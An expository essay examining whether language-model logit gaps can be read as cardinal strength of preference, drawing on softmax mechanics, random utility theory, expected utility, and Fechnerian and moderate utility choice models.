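# Whether a language model's logits show how strongly it prefers one thing to another

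## What is a logit, and why might it show strength of preference?

A large language model writes text one piece at a time. At each step it gives every possible next piece a score, called a logit, and these scores determine how likely each piece is to come next. When a prompt asks the model to pick one of two answers, the logit gap is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. Some researchers take the size of that gap to show how strongly the model prefers the first answer to the second.

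The idea has practical appeal because people now hand models decisions that involve tradeoffs. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) mentions negotiation, lending and advice to households on saving. Someone who delegates such a decision would like to know both which option the model favours and how much of one good it would give up for another. "Preference" here means a pattern in choices, as it does in much of economics, and does not imply that a model feels anything.

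### From logits to probabilities

The pieces of text, called tokens, are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives a simplified example with a vocabulary of only four words. After the text "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that".

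Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so they are not yet probabilities. A function called softmax converts them. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by the total:

P(i) = exp(u(i)) / Σ exp(u(j))

Here u(i) is the logit of token i, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. For "all", e to the power 1.2 is about 3.32. The total for the four words is about 7.49, so the probability of "all" is 3.32 / 7.49, or about 0.44.

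The software must then select a token. It could always take the most probable one, but Jurafsky and Martin note that this makes for generic and repetitive text, so most systems draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature (τ) controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by τ before applying softmax. With their four words, Jurafsky and Martin get these probabilities:

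| Token | Logit | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Lowering the temperature makes the top token more likely to be drawn, and raising it brings the probabilities closer to equal. The four words stay in the same order, from most to least likely, at every temperature.

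Now take any two answers, A and B. Softmax divides both by the same total, so the total cancels when we compare them. At temperature 1:

P(A) / P(B) = exp(u(A)) / exp(u(B)) = exp(u(A) − u(B))

The left side is the odds of A against B. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides shows that the logit gap equals the log-odds. At any other temperature τ, the log-odds equal the gap divided by τ.

Suppose A has a logit of 2.0 and B a logit of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so at temperature 1 the odds of A over B are e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1. If A and B are the only possible answers, the model picks A with probability 0.82. At temperature 0.5, the same logits give log-odds of 3, odds of about 20 to 1 and a probability of 0.95. The sampling software applies the temperature, which changes nothing inside the model, so anyone who wants to treat the gap as a fact about the model should use the logits from before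 that step.

### How researchers read a forced choice

A forced choice is a prompt that makes the model pick one of the listed options, usually by a label. Jurafsky and Martin use one to judge whether a review is positive or negative. Their prompt lists the choices (P) and (N) and ends with an open parenthesis, so the next token is almost certain to be one of the two letters. Buchanan and Foster use forced choices between investments. In one of their prompts, portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) of 10%, while portfolio B has 12% and 20%. They tell the model to reply with A or B only, and they end the prompt with the words "I choose Option".

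With an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download, a single pass through the prompt gives every logit. The vocabulary may contain several tokens for one label, such as "A" with and without a space in front, so Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of the variants. At temperature 1, this combines logits of 2.0 and 1.0 into a logit of about 2.3. Some probability also goes to tokens that are neither label. This doesn't change the odds of A against B, but a researcher who wants the probabilities of A and B to sum to one has to divide each by their total.

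Position is a bigger problem, since many models favour whichever option comes first. Buchanan and Foster therefore run each menu twice, with the labels swapped, and take half the difference between the two gaps. If A's logit is 2.1 higher than B's in the original order and 0.9 lower after the swap, the portfolios account for 1.5 of the original gap and the label or position for the other 0.6. The correction assumes that position adds the same amount to the gap both times.

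Providers of commercial models do not publish the logits, but some return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the softmax probabilities. These would work equally well, because at temperature 1 the difference between two log-probabilities is exactly the logit gap. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes an option that returns them for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Log-probabilities are becoming harder to get from newer models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop the option, along with the temperature setting, unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow. Anthropic's interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for log-probabilities, and Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, its Chinese-language guide, adds that Claude 4.7 and later reject any temperature below 1. A user of Google's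 developer forum reported, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that those two models return no log-probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does.

The remaining option is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If a model picks A in 82 of 100 runs at temperature 1, the estimated log-odds are log(82/18), or about 1.5, with a standard error of roughly a quarter of a logit. Counting is least accurate for large gaps, which may be the strongest preferences. A gap of 7 means odds of about 1,100 to 1, so 100 runs will usually contain no B, and the count then gives no finite estimate of the gap.

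Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, compare counting a model's answers with reading its probabilities directly. In their example, a model chooses between two brands of diapers, Pampers and Huggies, after Pampers cuts its price. If the probability of Pampers rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the more likely answer changes even though the probability has barely moved. If it rises from 0.01 to 0.49, Huggies is still the more likely answer despite the much larger shift. The probabilities show the size of each shift, which can't be recovered from a single answer when the model always picks the most likely token.

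Their method also covers answers that come late in a longer reply. They find the first token that settles the choice, which they call the pivot token, and record the probabilities of the alternatives at that point. They prove that the average of these probabilities over many runs equals the long-run frequency of each answer, if the software samples at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary. In their pricing experiment, reading probabilities cut the computation needed for accurate estimates by a factor of up to 20.

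When a model writes out reasoning first, though, the average can hide how strongly it favors an answer in each run. Suppose one model's gap at the pivot token is +4 in half its runs and −4 in the other half, while another model's gap is always zero. Both pick A half the time, so a count of answers can't show that the first model strongly favors one option in each run while the second is always evenly balanced.

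### The case for reading the gap as a difference in utility

In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) traces the use of the softmax formula in the study of human choice to two sources. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed what economists now call a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed value, chance adds some noise to it, and the person takes the option with the highest total. Thurstone assumed the noise was normally distributed. In 1959 Duncan Luce started instead from the axiom that the odds between two options should stay the same when further options become available. It follows that each option's probability is proportional to a positive score of its own.

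Daniel McFadden, who later shared a Nobel prize in economics, connected the two. If the noise is independent and identically distributed across options, a random utility model produces Luce's formula exactly when the noise has one particular skewed distribution. McFadden called it Weibull, and the usual name today is Gumbel. The resulting model is the conditional logit, the subject of McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*:

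P(i) = exp(V(i)) / Σ exp(V(j))

V(i) is the systematic part of option i's utility, the part that is not noise. Economists have applied such models to choices of occupation, home and mode of travel.

Softmax at temperature 1 is the same formula with the logit u(i) in the place of V(i). Buchanan and Foster state the match for any temperature. Sampling a token from softmax is equivalent to computing

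U(i) = u(i) + τ·ε(i)

with independent standard Gumbel noise ε(i) for each token, and then taking the token with the highest U(i). The two-option case is easy to check. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution, so A wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))/τ)), which is what softmax gives. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) contains a short proof for any number of options. Computer scientists know the result as the Gumbel-max trick, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) relies on it to sample from language models.

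So far, we have only seen that the formulas coincide. The stronger argument is that researchers can read directly from a language model the quantity that McFadden's successors have to estimate. An economist who studies commuters sees that a person took the bus, but has to infer the hidden utilities of bus and car from many such choices, using an assumption about noise that nobody can check directly. In a language model, the noise comes from the sampling software, its scale is a known setting, and anyone with the model's weights can print out the systematic term, which is the logit. In their conference slides, *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) call the logit "a cardinal utility index over tokens" and add that this is "not an analogy". "Cardinal" means that the size of the difference between two values is meaningful, as well as their order.

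The mathematics is correct, but it proves less than the slides suggest. The equivalence holds for every softmax, whatever the scores represent. In the four-word example, it gives "all" a utility of 1.2 as the continuation of "So long and thanks for", and nobody would take that as evidence of what a model wants. A loaded die has a random utility representation too, because we can write its probabilities as a softmax by using their logarithms as the logits.

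Logits can be called utilities only if the gaps between them also track differences in what the options are worth. Buchanan and Foster's article is more careful on this point than the slides. It treats the axioms of rational choice as restrictions to test, not as consequences of the architecture. It writes the logit as u = κV + ζ, where V is value, ζ is a constant shared by all tokens in a prompt, and κ is a scale factor, the number of logit units per unit of value. The article assumes that κ stays the same from prompt to prompt. Sun and Zhang work with the same probabilities but claim less for them, calling the parallel with utility "methodological rather than ontological".

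Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960 that Luce's axiom fails when two options are near-copies. In McFadden's version, people are indifferent between a pony and a bicycle, and then a second bicycle becomes available that differs only in colour. Half of them should still take the pony, leaving a quarter for each bicycle, but Luce's formula, with three equal scores, predicts a third each. A language model can avoid this error, because adding an option changes the prompt and the model computes new logits. But for the pony to keep its half, the gap between its logit and the first bicycle's must grow from 0 to log 2, about 0.69, even though neither option has become better or worse.

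### Four claims about the gap

Talk of "strength of preference" can cover four separate claims, which need increasingly strong assumptions.

The weakest claim is that logit gaps rank options. If A has a higher logit than B, the model picks A more often than B at every temperature. Only the sign of the gap matters, so a researcher who has controlled for the effects of option labels and position needs to assume little about scale.

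A stronger claim is that the gaps between logits within one prompt measure how much more the model prefers one option to another. On this reading, if options A, B and C have logits of 3, 2 and 0, the model's preference for B over C is twice as strong as its preference for A over B. Logits of 3, 2.9 and 0 would give the same ranking, but the preference for B over C would be 29 times as strong as the preference for A over B.

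Comparing gaps across prompts or across models also requires κ to be the same in each. Suppose a model shows a gap of 1.5 between two portfolios and a gap of 3.0 between two holiday plans. The holiday preference is twice as strong only if κ is the same in both prompts. If κ is twice as large in the holiday prompt, the two gaps represent equal differences in value.

The most demanding claim is that logit gaps can be added across people. Suppose a town asks a model what would suit each resident. The model favours a park over a library by 2 logits for Ana, and the library over the park by 1 logit for Ben. Adding the gaps favours the park, which implies that Ana would gain more from it than Ben would lose. This interpersonal comparison requires a logit to stand for the same amount of benefit in both cases, and the model's scores to track what Ana and Ben would each gain or lose.

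## What does economics require of a measure of strength of preference?

If logits of 3, 2 and 0 for options A, B and C measure strength of preference, then the model prefers B to C twice as strongly as it prefers A to B. Economists have argued since the early twentieth century about when the differences between such numbers can be interpreted this way. They first ask whether numbers with different gaps would fit the same evidence. If so, the evidence gives no reason to think the original gaps measure strength of preference.

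### Ordinal and cardinal utility

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. If the function is ordinal, only the ranking is meaningful, and any increasing transformation of the function works equally well. If it is cardinal, the only allowable changes are positive affine transformations, which multiply every value by the same positive number and then add the same constant. *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis* (Moscati, 2013) traces this definition of "cardinal" to debates between 1909 and 1944.

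Take someone who prefers coffee to tea and tea to water:

| Numbers used | Water | Tea | Coffee | Tea minus water | Coffee minus tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| u² | 1 | 16 | 36 | 15 | 20 |
| 2u + 10 | 12 | 18 | 22 | 6 | 4 |

Every row ranks the drinks in the same order. In the top row, the step from water to tea is 1.5 times as large as the step from tea to coffee. Squaring the numbers makes the step from tea to coffee the larger one. Doubling them and adding ten changes the size of both steps but leaves their ratio at 1.5. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but if the temperature rose twice as much on Monday as on Tuesday in Celsius, it also did in Fahrenheit.

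Buchanan and Foster assume that u = κV + ζ, which makes the logit a positive affine transformation of value. If this holds, ratios of logit gaps within a prompt equal ratios of differences in value. If the logit is instead some curved increasing function of value, logits still rank the options by value, but their gaps no longer give these ratios.

### Why choices seem to reveal only a ranking

Nineteenth-century economists mostly thought of utility as a psychological quantity, and they argued over how precisely anyone could measure it, as Fishburn (1988) recounts in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*. Vilfredo Pareto and his successors found that they could explain what people buy without measuring utility, using only the order in which people rank combinations of goods.

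Ordinalists argue that a person's choices show an observer the order of her preferences but not their strength. A customer who takes coffee when tea is also on offer shows that she ranks coffee higher, but she would have done the same whether she liked coffee slightly more or vastly more. Watching her choose among further drinks reveals the rest of her ranking, but still not how much she prefers one drink to another. *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility* (Batley, 2007) gives the formal version for a finite set of options. Suppose a person can compare any two options (completeness), and whenever she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C (transitivity). Then there are numbers that reproduce all her choices, and so does any increasing function of those numbers.

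Lionel Robbins argued in a 1932 essay that economics needs only the order in which a person ranks alternatives, and that no observation could compare one person's satisfaction with another's. John Hicks rebuilt the theory of demand in 1939 from the "indifference map", a record of which combinations of goods a person ranks equally and which she ranks higher, and insisted that "nothing more can be allowed". Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, point out that Hicks's restriction makes it meaningless to say that someone prefers hot chocolate to coffee more intensely than she prefers tea to herbal tea.

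Baccelli and Mongin separate three claims that ordinalists tended to treat as one: utility only represents preferences, preferences only rank options, and choices only reveal that ranking. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, because if people also rank the differences between options, a utility function can represent those rankings too. Pareto had already written that a consumer might know whether one change in her basket of goods pleased her more than another, but he thought such comparisons too imprecise for science.

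The ordinalist argument is therefore sound when the only evidence is choices in which the chooser is certain to get whichever option they pick. Economists who wanted to bring back cardinal utility had to find other evidence.

### Choices among lotteries

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern based their measure of utility on choices between lotteries, in which each outcome has a stated probability. An observer has to see which lottery a person chooses from each of enough pairs. A sure outcome counts as a lottery that gives that outcome with probability 1.

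The theory rests on axioms about these choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern expressed theirs tersely, and Fishburn uses a later version with three conditions:

- *Order.* The person ranks all lotteries consistently, with ties allowed.
- *Independence.* If she prefers lottery p to lottery q, she also prefers a mixture of p with any third lottery r to the same mixture of q with r. Someone who prefers coffee to tea should prefer a coin flip between coffee and water to a coin flip between tea and water.
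- *Continuity.* If she prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture of them is worse. This rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability could offset them.

If her choices satisfy all three conditions, there is a utility function u such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of u weighted by the probabilities. To construct u, an observer can set the utility of coffee to 1 and the utility of water to 0. The observer then finds the probability p at which she is indifferent between tea for sure and a lottery that gives coffee with probability p and water otherwise. The utility of tea is p.

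Suppose p is 0.6. She then prefers tea for sure to a fair coin flip between coffee and water, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. If we square the three utilities, they still predict her choices between sure options, but they no longer predict this one. Tea drops to 0.36 while the coin flip still averages 0.5, so the squared utilities wrongly predict that she will choose the coin flip. More generally, any two utility functions that predict all her lottery choices by averaging must be positive affine transformations of each other.

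The words "by averaging" matter because, as Baccelli and Mongin point out, one could also represent the same preferences by squaring the expected utility of each whole lottery. Tea would then score 0.36 and the coin flip 0.25, so tea would still rank higher. They call the utility function "relatively cardinal", meaning that it is unique up to positive affine transformation only if one has already decided to represent preferences by expected utility.

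Many people violate the axioms. The French economist Maurice Allais drew attention to this in the early 1950s, and Fishburn reports that many later studies found systematic violations. When someone's choices break the independence axiom, no function u can represent those choices by its average over each lottery's outcomes, so the person has no lottery-based utility to measure.

A person may also not act on the probability they are told. In 1957 Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel needed an event that their subjects would treat as equally likely to happen or not. Subjects seemed to favour heads or tails on a coin, and odd or even numbers on an ordinary die. According to Baccelli and Mongin, the experimenters ended up using a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its faces. They could then estimate utilities for gains and losses of a few cents, but the data did not settle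 whether the subjects obeyed expected utility theory.

### Direct comparison of differences

The other way to recover cardinal utility is to ask people to compare differences in utility directly. In 1934 the economist Oskar Lange took up Pareto's remark about comparing changes and claimed that such comparisons led to cardinal utility. His proof was faulty, and the mathematician Franz Alt supplied a correct one in 1936.

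The evidence now consists of comparisons between two changes. For any options w, x, y and z, the observer needs to know whether going from x to w is at least as large an improvement as going from z to y. A utility function represents these comparisons if

(x → w) is at least as large as (z → y) exactly when u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z)

Fishburn describes how to construct the scale for money. The researcher asks a person for the amount x at which she prefers $100 to x as strongly as she prefers x to $0. If she answers $40, then $40 lies halfway between $0 and $100 in utility. The researcher then asks for the amounts halfway in utility between $0 and $40 and between $40 and $100, and continues in this way to trace the whole utility curve.

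These comparisons must also satisfy axioms. They must rank changes consistently, and reversing both changes must reverse the comparison. For example, if going from water to tea is a bigger gain than going from tea to coffee, then going from tea back to water is a bigger loss than going from coffee back to tea. Changes must also add up, so that two larger steps in a row make a larger total than two smaller ones. There must also be enough options to fill the gaps between other options, or some substitute for them. Under these conditions, u is unique up to positive affine transformation among functions that represent the comparisons by subtraction.

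The number of options matters for logits because a forced choice lists only a few. Suppose we know only that the step in preference from C to B is larger than the step from B to A. Logits of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C fit that judgment, and so do logits of 3, 2.9 and 0. Only further comparisons, with options in between, can decide between the two sets.

Representing strength of preference by subtraction is also a convention. Baccelli and Mongin show that if differences in u represent a set of comparisons, ratios of e^u represent the same comparisons. Softmax turns logits into odds in the same way, so we cannot use judgments about which change is larger to decide whether to describe a preference as a gap of 1.5 or as odds of 4.5 to 1.

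Roy Allen objected in 1935 that no act of choice expresses a comparison between the strengths of two preferences, so economists would have to rely on introspection or on asking people. Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet replied in 1955 with three kinds of choice that might express one. Someone who owns two things could say how much she would pay to replace each with a particular alternative. She could say how much work she would do for each replacement. Or she could pick one of the two replacements. Suppes and Winet gave the example of a housewife who owns a toaster and a floor waxer, and who may trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender.

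Measuring strength of preference by what a person would pay or how long they would work brings in another good, money or time, and assumes that a dollar or an hour matters equally whichever appliance is involved. The exchange method avoids that assumption. It works most naturally when both exchanges are improvements, since otherwise the experimenter has to force the person to accept one of two losses. If the reversal axiom holds, the experimenter can instead ask about the reverse exchanges, which are improvements, and infer how the person compares the losses.

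Baccelli and Mongin conclude that choices between exchanges can reveal differences in preference, but that lotteries and choice frequencies, the other sources Suppes considered, cannot. Their defence of exchanges is mostly theoretical. Luce and Suppes wrote in 1965 that they knew of no experiment that had used either payment or exchange to measure utility differences.

### Why lottery utility may not be strength of preference

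Both methods yield a scale that is unique up to positive affine transformation, so it is tempting to assume that they yield the same scale. Simple algebra adds to the temptation. Suppose a person prefers a coin flip between w and z to a coin flip between x and y. Then

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(x) + ½u(y)

and rearranging gives u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z). This looks like a statement that she prefers w to x more strongly than y to z.

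Luce and Raiffa rejected that reading in 1957. The rearrangement is valid arithmetic, but the axioms behind u concern only which lotteries a person prefers, not how strongly she prefers one outcome to another. A difference in u therefore measures strength of preference only under an additional assumption.

Two imaginary people, Carla and Dev, both choose among lotteries as if they were maximizing the average square root of the money. Each is therefore indifferent between $25 for sure and a coin flip between $0 and $100, since √25 = 5 is the average of √0 and √100. For Carla, the first $25 matters as much as the next $75, and she has no separate feeling about risk. Dev says that every dollar matters equally to him, but he dislikes uncertainty enough to value the coin flip at only $25. Because they make the same choice between any two lotteries, an observer could not learn from any number of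 those choices that $25 is halfway up the scale from $0 to $100 for Carla but only a quarter of the way up for Dev.

The curve of a lottery-based utility function thus reflects both how quickly further gains lose importance and how much the person dislikes risk. Daniel Bernoulli's theory of 1738 did not separate the two. In Fishburn's version of Bernoulli's example, a prudent person refuses an even chance of winning $21,000 or losing $20,000. Bernoulli explained the refusal by supposing that each extra dollar matters less than the one before and averaging the resulting values. This explains why Carla would refuse the bet, but not why Dev would, since his reason is different.

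Several economists made this point soon after von Neumann and Morgenstern's book appeared. Kenneth Arrow noted in 1951 that one could square the lottery-based scale and describe the same person as maximising the expected square root of the new numbers. He saw no reason to give the original scale special ethical importance. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1954 that earlier economists and von Neumann and Morgenstern had defined utility by different procedures, and that the results of one need not predict the results of the other. In 1958 William Baumol called von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility "the cardinal utility which is ordinal", because it is based entirely on rankings of lotteries.

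### The case for identifying the two

John Harsanyi disagreed. In the 1950s he proved theorems in which the overall good is a sum of individuals' lottery-based utilities. He took these theorems to support utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being, but they do so only if lottery-based utility measures well-being. Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had never shown that it does, and John Weymark later formalised the objection.

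Harsanyi's main reply was that Sen would have us use lottery-based utilities to represent a person's interests in every calculation, then refuse to call them a measure of the person's welfare. He called this an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", in a passage Greaves quotes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. He also held that attitudes to risk mainly reflect how important the possible outcomes are to a person, so that someone accepts poor odds on a large prize because the prize matters a lot to her. A follower of Harsanyi could say that Dev is mistaken about himself and that his choices show how much the first $25 really matters to him.

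Greaves defends Harsanyi on different grounds. She tentatively concludes that the meaning of words such as "well-being" was partly indeterminate before decision theory. People used them to rank lives and situations, but that use didn't settle which of several cardinal scales they meant. If so, Harsanyi was free to pick the lottery-based scale, and he wasn't confusing it with a more correct one.

Greaves's argument may well settle what we are entitled to call Dev's lottery-based utility, but Carla and Dev would still give different answers if someone asked them for the midpoint between $0 and $100. Someone could deny that they really differ by replying that Dev is mistaken about himself. They would then need evidence that his answers are less trustworthy than his choices, and his choices alone can't provide it.

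Other attempts to close the gap have had limited success. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considered two, both involving the philosopher John Broome. He found that one gives no compelling reason to treat lottery-based utility as cardinal. He found that the other works by adding a strength-of-preference relation to the axioms, which means accepting the critics' point that the lottery axioms alone are not enough. Dietrich (2025), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, constructed a separate measure of welfare and described lottery-based utility as a hybrid of welfare and the person's attitude to risk in welfare. In those terms, Dev is averse to risk in welfare and Carla is neutral to it.

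### What a logit would have to match

Economists still disagree about whether a utility function corresponds to anything in a person's mind, as Moscati (2023) notes in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*. A language model certainly contains numbers, its logits, but whether they measure strength of preference remains open. Harsanyi and his critics disagree about which evidence counts, but both would reject a number that matched neither choices between lotteries nor judgments of how much better one option is than another.

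Each method gives a definite test. Return to the model with logits of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C. If these are lottery-based utilities, B lies two-thirds of the way from C to A:

p = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)) = (2 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 2/3

A researcher can offer the model a forced choice between B for sure and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. She then varies p until the logit gap between the two answers, corrected for label and position, is zero. This should happen at p = 2/3. If the logits had been 3, 2.9 and 0, it should happen at about p = 0.97. She only needs to find where the gap is zero, so she doesn't have to assume that the lottery prompts share a scale factor with the original prompt.

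If the gap vanishes at 0.9 instead, the logits rank the three options correctly but misplace B. The researcher would also have to check the axioms. For instance, she could mix the same extra outcome into both sides of a choice and see whether the model still favours the same side. If it doesn't, it has no lottery-based utility for its logits to match. She would also need evidence that the model treats a stated 50% chance as an even chance. Davidson, Suppes and Siegel used their die because of this problem.

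A researcher could test the logits against judged differences by offering the model exchanges. Suppose the model's user owns one C and one B, and the model may either trade the C for another B or trade the B for an A. If the logits of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, the model should trade the C, because the step from C to B is two logits and the step from B to A is only one. A model with logits of 3, 2.9 and 0 should make the same choice, so this comparison alone is a weak test. Adding a fourth option D, with a logit of 1 in the same prompt, makes the test much stricter. The steps from C to D, from D to B and from B to A are then all one logit, so the model should be indifferent between any two of these three exchanges.

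If a model's choices resembled Dev's, its logits could match its lottery choices or its judged differences, but not both. A researcher who reported that such a model prefers B to C "twice as strongly" as A to B would have to say which of the two she had measured.

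## Does choosing something more reliably mean wanting it more?

A researcher has to ask the model new questions to test logits against lotteries or exchanges. A third way of measuring strength of preference needs only how often a chooser takes one option over another. A logit gap already contains that information, since it equals the log-odds of the two answers. If a woman takes coffee over tea 95% of the time and tea over water 60% of the time, she may well prefer coffee to tea more strongly than she prefers tea to water. Whether this inference holds in general depends on what besides value makes a choice reliable.

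### Utility from choice probabilities

People often choose differently when offered the same two options again. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, pointed out that theories such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's don't account for this. One could count anyone who switches between two options as indifferent between them, but they thought this would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". Instead, they built the utility scale from the probabilities of choosing one option over another.

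The method comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, which Gustav Fechner pioneered in the nineteenth century. Suppose people can tell a 100-gram weight from a 110-gram one as often as they can tell 200 grams from 220. A psychophysicist who follows Fechner then treats the two differences as equal on the scale of sensation. A Fechnerian model of choice does the same with utility:

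P(x, y) = F(u(x) − u(y))

P(x, y) is the probability of choosing x when the only alternative is y. The link function F converts the utility of x minus the utility of y into this probability. F rises with that difference and equals 1/2 when the difference is zero. Because the same F applies to every pair of options, two pairs with equal differences in utility must have equal choice probabilities, however much the pairs differ otherwise.

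Gérard Debreu proved in 1958 that such a utility function exists if the probabilities satisfy three conditions, which Davidson and Marschak list:

- *Solvability.* If x beats y 80% of the time and beats z 60% of the time, then for any probability in between, such as 70%, there is some option that x beats with that probability.
- *The quadruple condition.* If w beats x at least as often as y beats z, then w beats y at least as often as x beats z.
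- *Continuity.* The probability that x beats z depends continuously on the probabilities that x beats y and that y beats z.

The quadruple condition follows from arithmetic. If u(w) − u(x) is at least u(y) − u(z), then adding u(x) − u(y) to both sides shows that u(w) − u(y) is at least u(x) − u(z).

Even quite orderly choices can violate the quadruple condition, as Ryan (2018) shows with a constructed example in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*. Each option has a score between 0 and 1, and an option with score s beats one with a lower score t with probability ½ + ½s²(s − t). Let W, X, Y and Z have scores of 1, 7/8, 1/2 and 0. W beats X 56% of the time, and Y beats Z equally often. The quadruple condition then requires W to beat Y exactly as often as X beats Z, but the formula gives 75% for W over Y and 83% for X over Z. This chooser ranks the options consistently, but no assignment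 of utilities makes her choice probabilities depend only on utility differences.

When Debreu's conditions hold, u is unique up to positive affine transformation. Baccelli and Mongin add that, as with lotteries and exchanges, this is true only once one has decided to represent the choices by subtracting values of u.

The result also relies on the many options that solvability guarantees, and a forced choice has only a few. Suppose the model with logits of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C gives the matching probabilities when separate prompts offer each pair. It then chooses A over B 73% of the time, B over C 88% and A over C 95%. If A has a utility of 1 and C has a utility of 0, B's utility must be above 1/2, because B beats C more often than A beats B. But any value between 1/2 and 1 fits, since some increasing F reproduces all three percentages for each one. The researcher has to assume a particular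 F to place B at 2/3, as the logits do.

### Luce's rule and softmax

Softmax, which has the same form as Luce's choice rule, makes that assumption. With two options, it gives

P(x, y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))))

This is a Fechnerian model whose F is the logistic function.

Luce's rule restricts choices more tightly than Debreu's conditions do. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon) describes the restriction in terms of cycles. If someone chooses once from each pair among x, y and z, the probability that she chooses x over y, y over z and z over x must equal the probability that she makes the three opposite choices. Taking logarithms shows that the log-odds of x over z must be the sum of the log-odds of x over y and of y over z. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, Luce's rule predicts that A beats C 95% of the time. A model with a normal F, known as a probit model,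 predicts 96%, so it would take a great many choices to tell the two models apart.

When one prompt lists A, B and C together, the model's logits can't violate Luce's rule, because the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C always equals the gap between A and C. Testing whether a language model's choices follow the rule requires a separate prompt for each pair. The gap might then be 1 between A and B and 2 between B and C, but not 3 between A and C.

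### A trip to Paris and one more dollar

A traveller offered a trip to Paris, or the same trip plus one dollar, will choose the trip with the dollar almost every time, although a dollar hardly matters to her. If she has to choose between Paris and Rome, she may pick each about half the time even though she cares a great deal about how her holiday turns out, because each city is better in some ways and worse in others.

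He and Natenzon trace the trips to the psychologist Amos Tversky, who adapted an example that other writers credit to the statistician Leonard Savage. In Savage's version, a child can't decide between a pony and a bicycle. The child still can't decide when the bicycle comes with a bell, but immediately picks it over the same bicycle without one.

No Fechnerian model can fit this pattern. Suppose the traveller chooses Paris over Rome half the time and Paris plus a dollar over plain Paris 99% of the time. In a Fechnerian model, the even split means that Paris and Rome have equal utility, so she should also choose Paris plus a dollar over Rome 99% of the time. She would probably choose it only about 50% of the time, because a dollar is too little to affect her choice between the two cities. In log-odds, the step from Rome to Paris is 0 and the step from Paris to Paris plus a dollar is 4.6, so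 the model requires the two steps together to be 4.6, but they are probably close to 0.

Davidson and Marschak had noticed a related difficulty. If a person always takes six cents over five and always takes a large sum over nothing, a Fechnerian model makes the two differences in utility equal, which they called "intuitively absurd". They suggested setting aside choices made with probability 0 or 1, but had not worked out how to change the axioms to allow for this. Setting those choices aside would not help with the trips, because the same problem arises when someone takes the extra dollar 99% of the time.

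### Dividing by a distance

The psychologist Henry Halff proposed a model in 1976 that allows for the difference between the two comparisons. He and Natenzon call it the moderate utility model:

P(x, y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y))

The new term d(x, y) is the distance between the options, which grows as they become less alike and harder to compare. It obeys the usual rules for distances, including the triangle inequality, so going from x to z through y is never shorter than going directly. A Fechnerian model is the special case in which every pair of different options is the same distance apart.

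Suppose now that the traveller does value Paris somewhat more than Rome. With made-up numbers and a logistic F, the model gives:

| Choice | Difference in value | Distance | Ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris plus $1 over Paris | 0.01 | 0.002 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Paris over Rome | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The difference in value between Paris and Rome is 200 times the value of the dollar, but the ratio for the dollar is ten times the ratio for the cities. With a logistic F, the ratio equals the log-odds, so anyone who treated log-odds as differences in value would misjudge the relative size of these two differences by a factor of 2,000.

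He and Natenzon write that the ratio "can be interpreted as the strength of preference". In debates over cardinal utility, "strength of preference" means the difference in value alone. By He and Natenzon's definition, the traveller prefers the extra dollar ten times as strongly as she prefers Paris to Rome. The definition is valid and predicts her choices, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know what she would give up to get the option she prefers.

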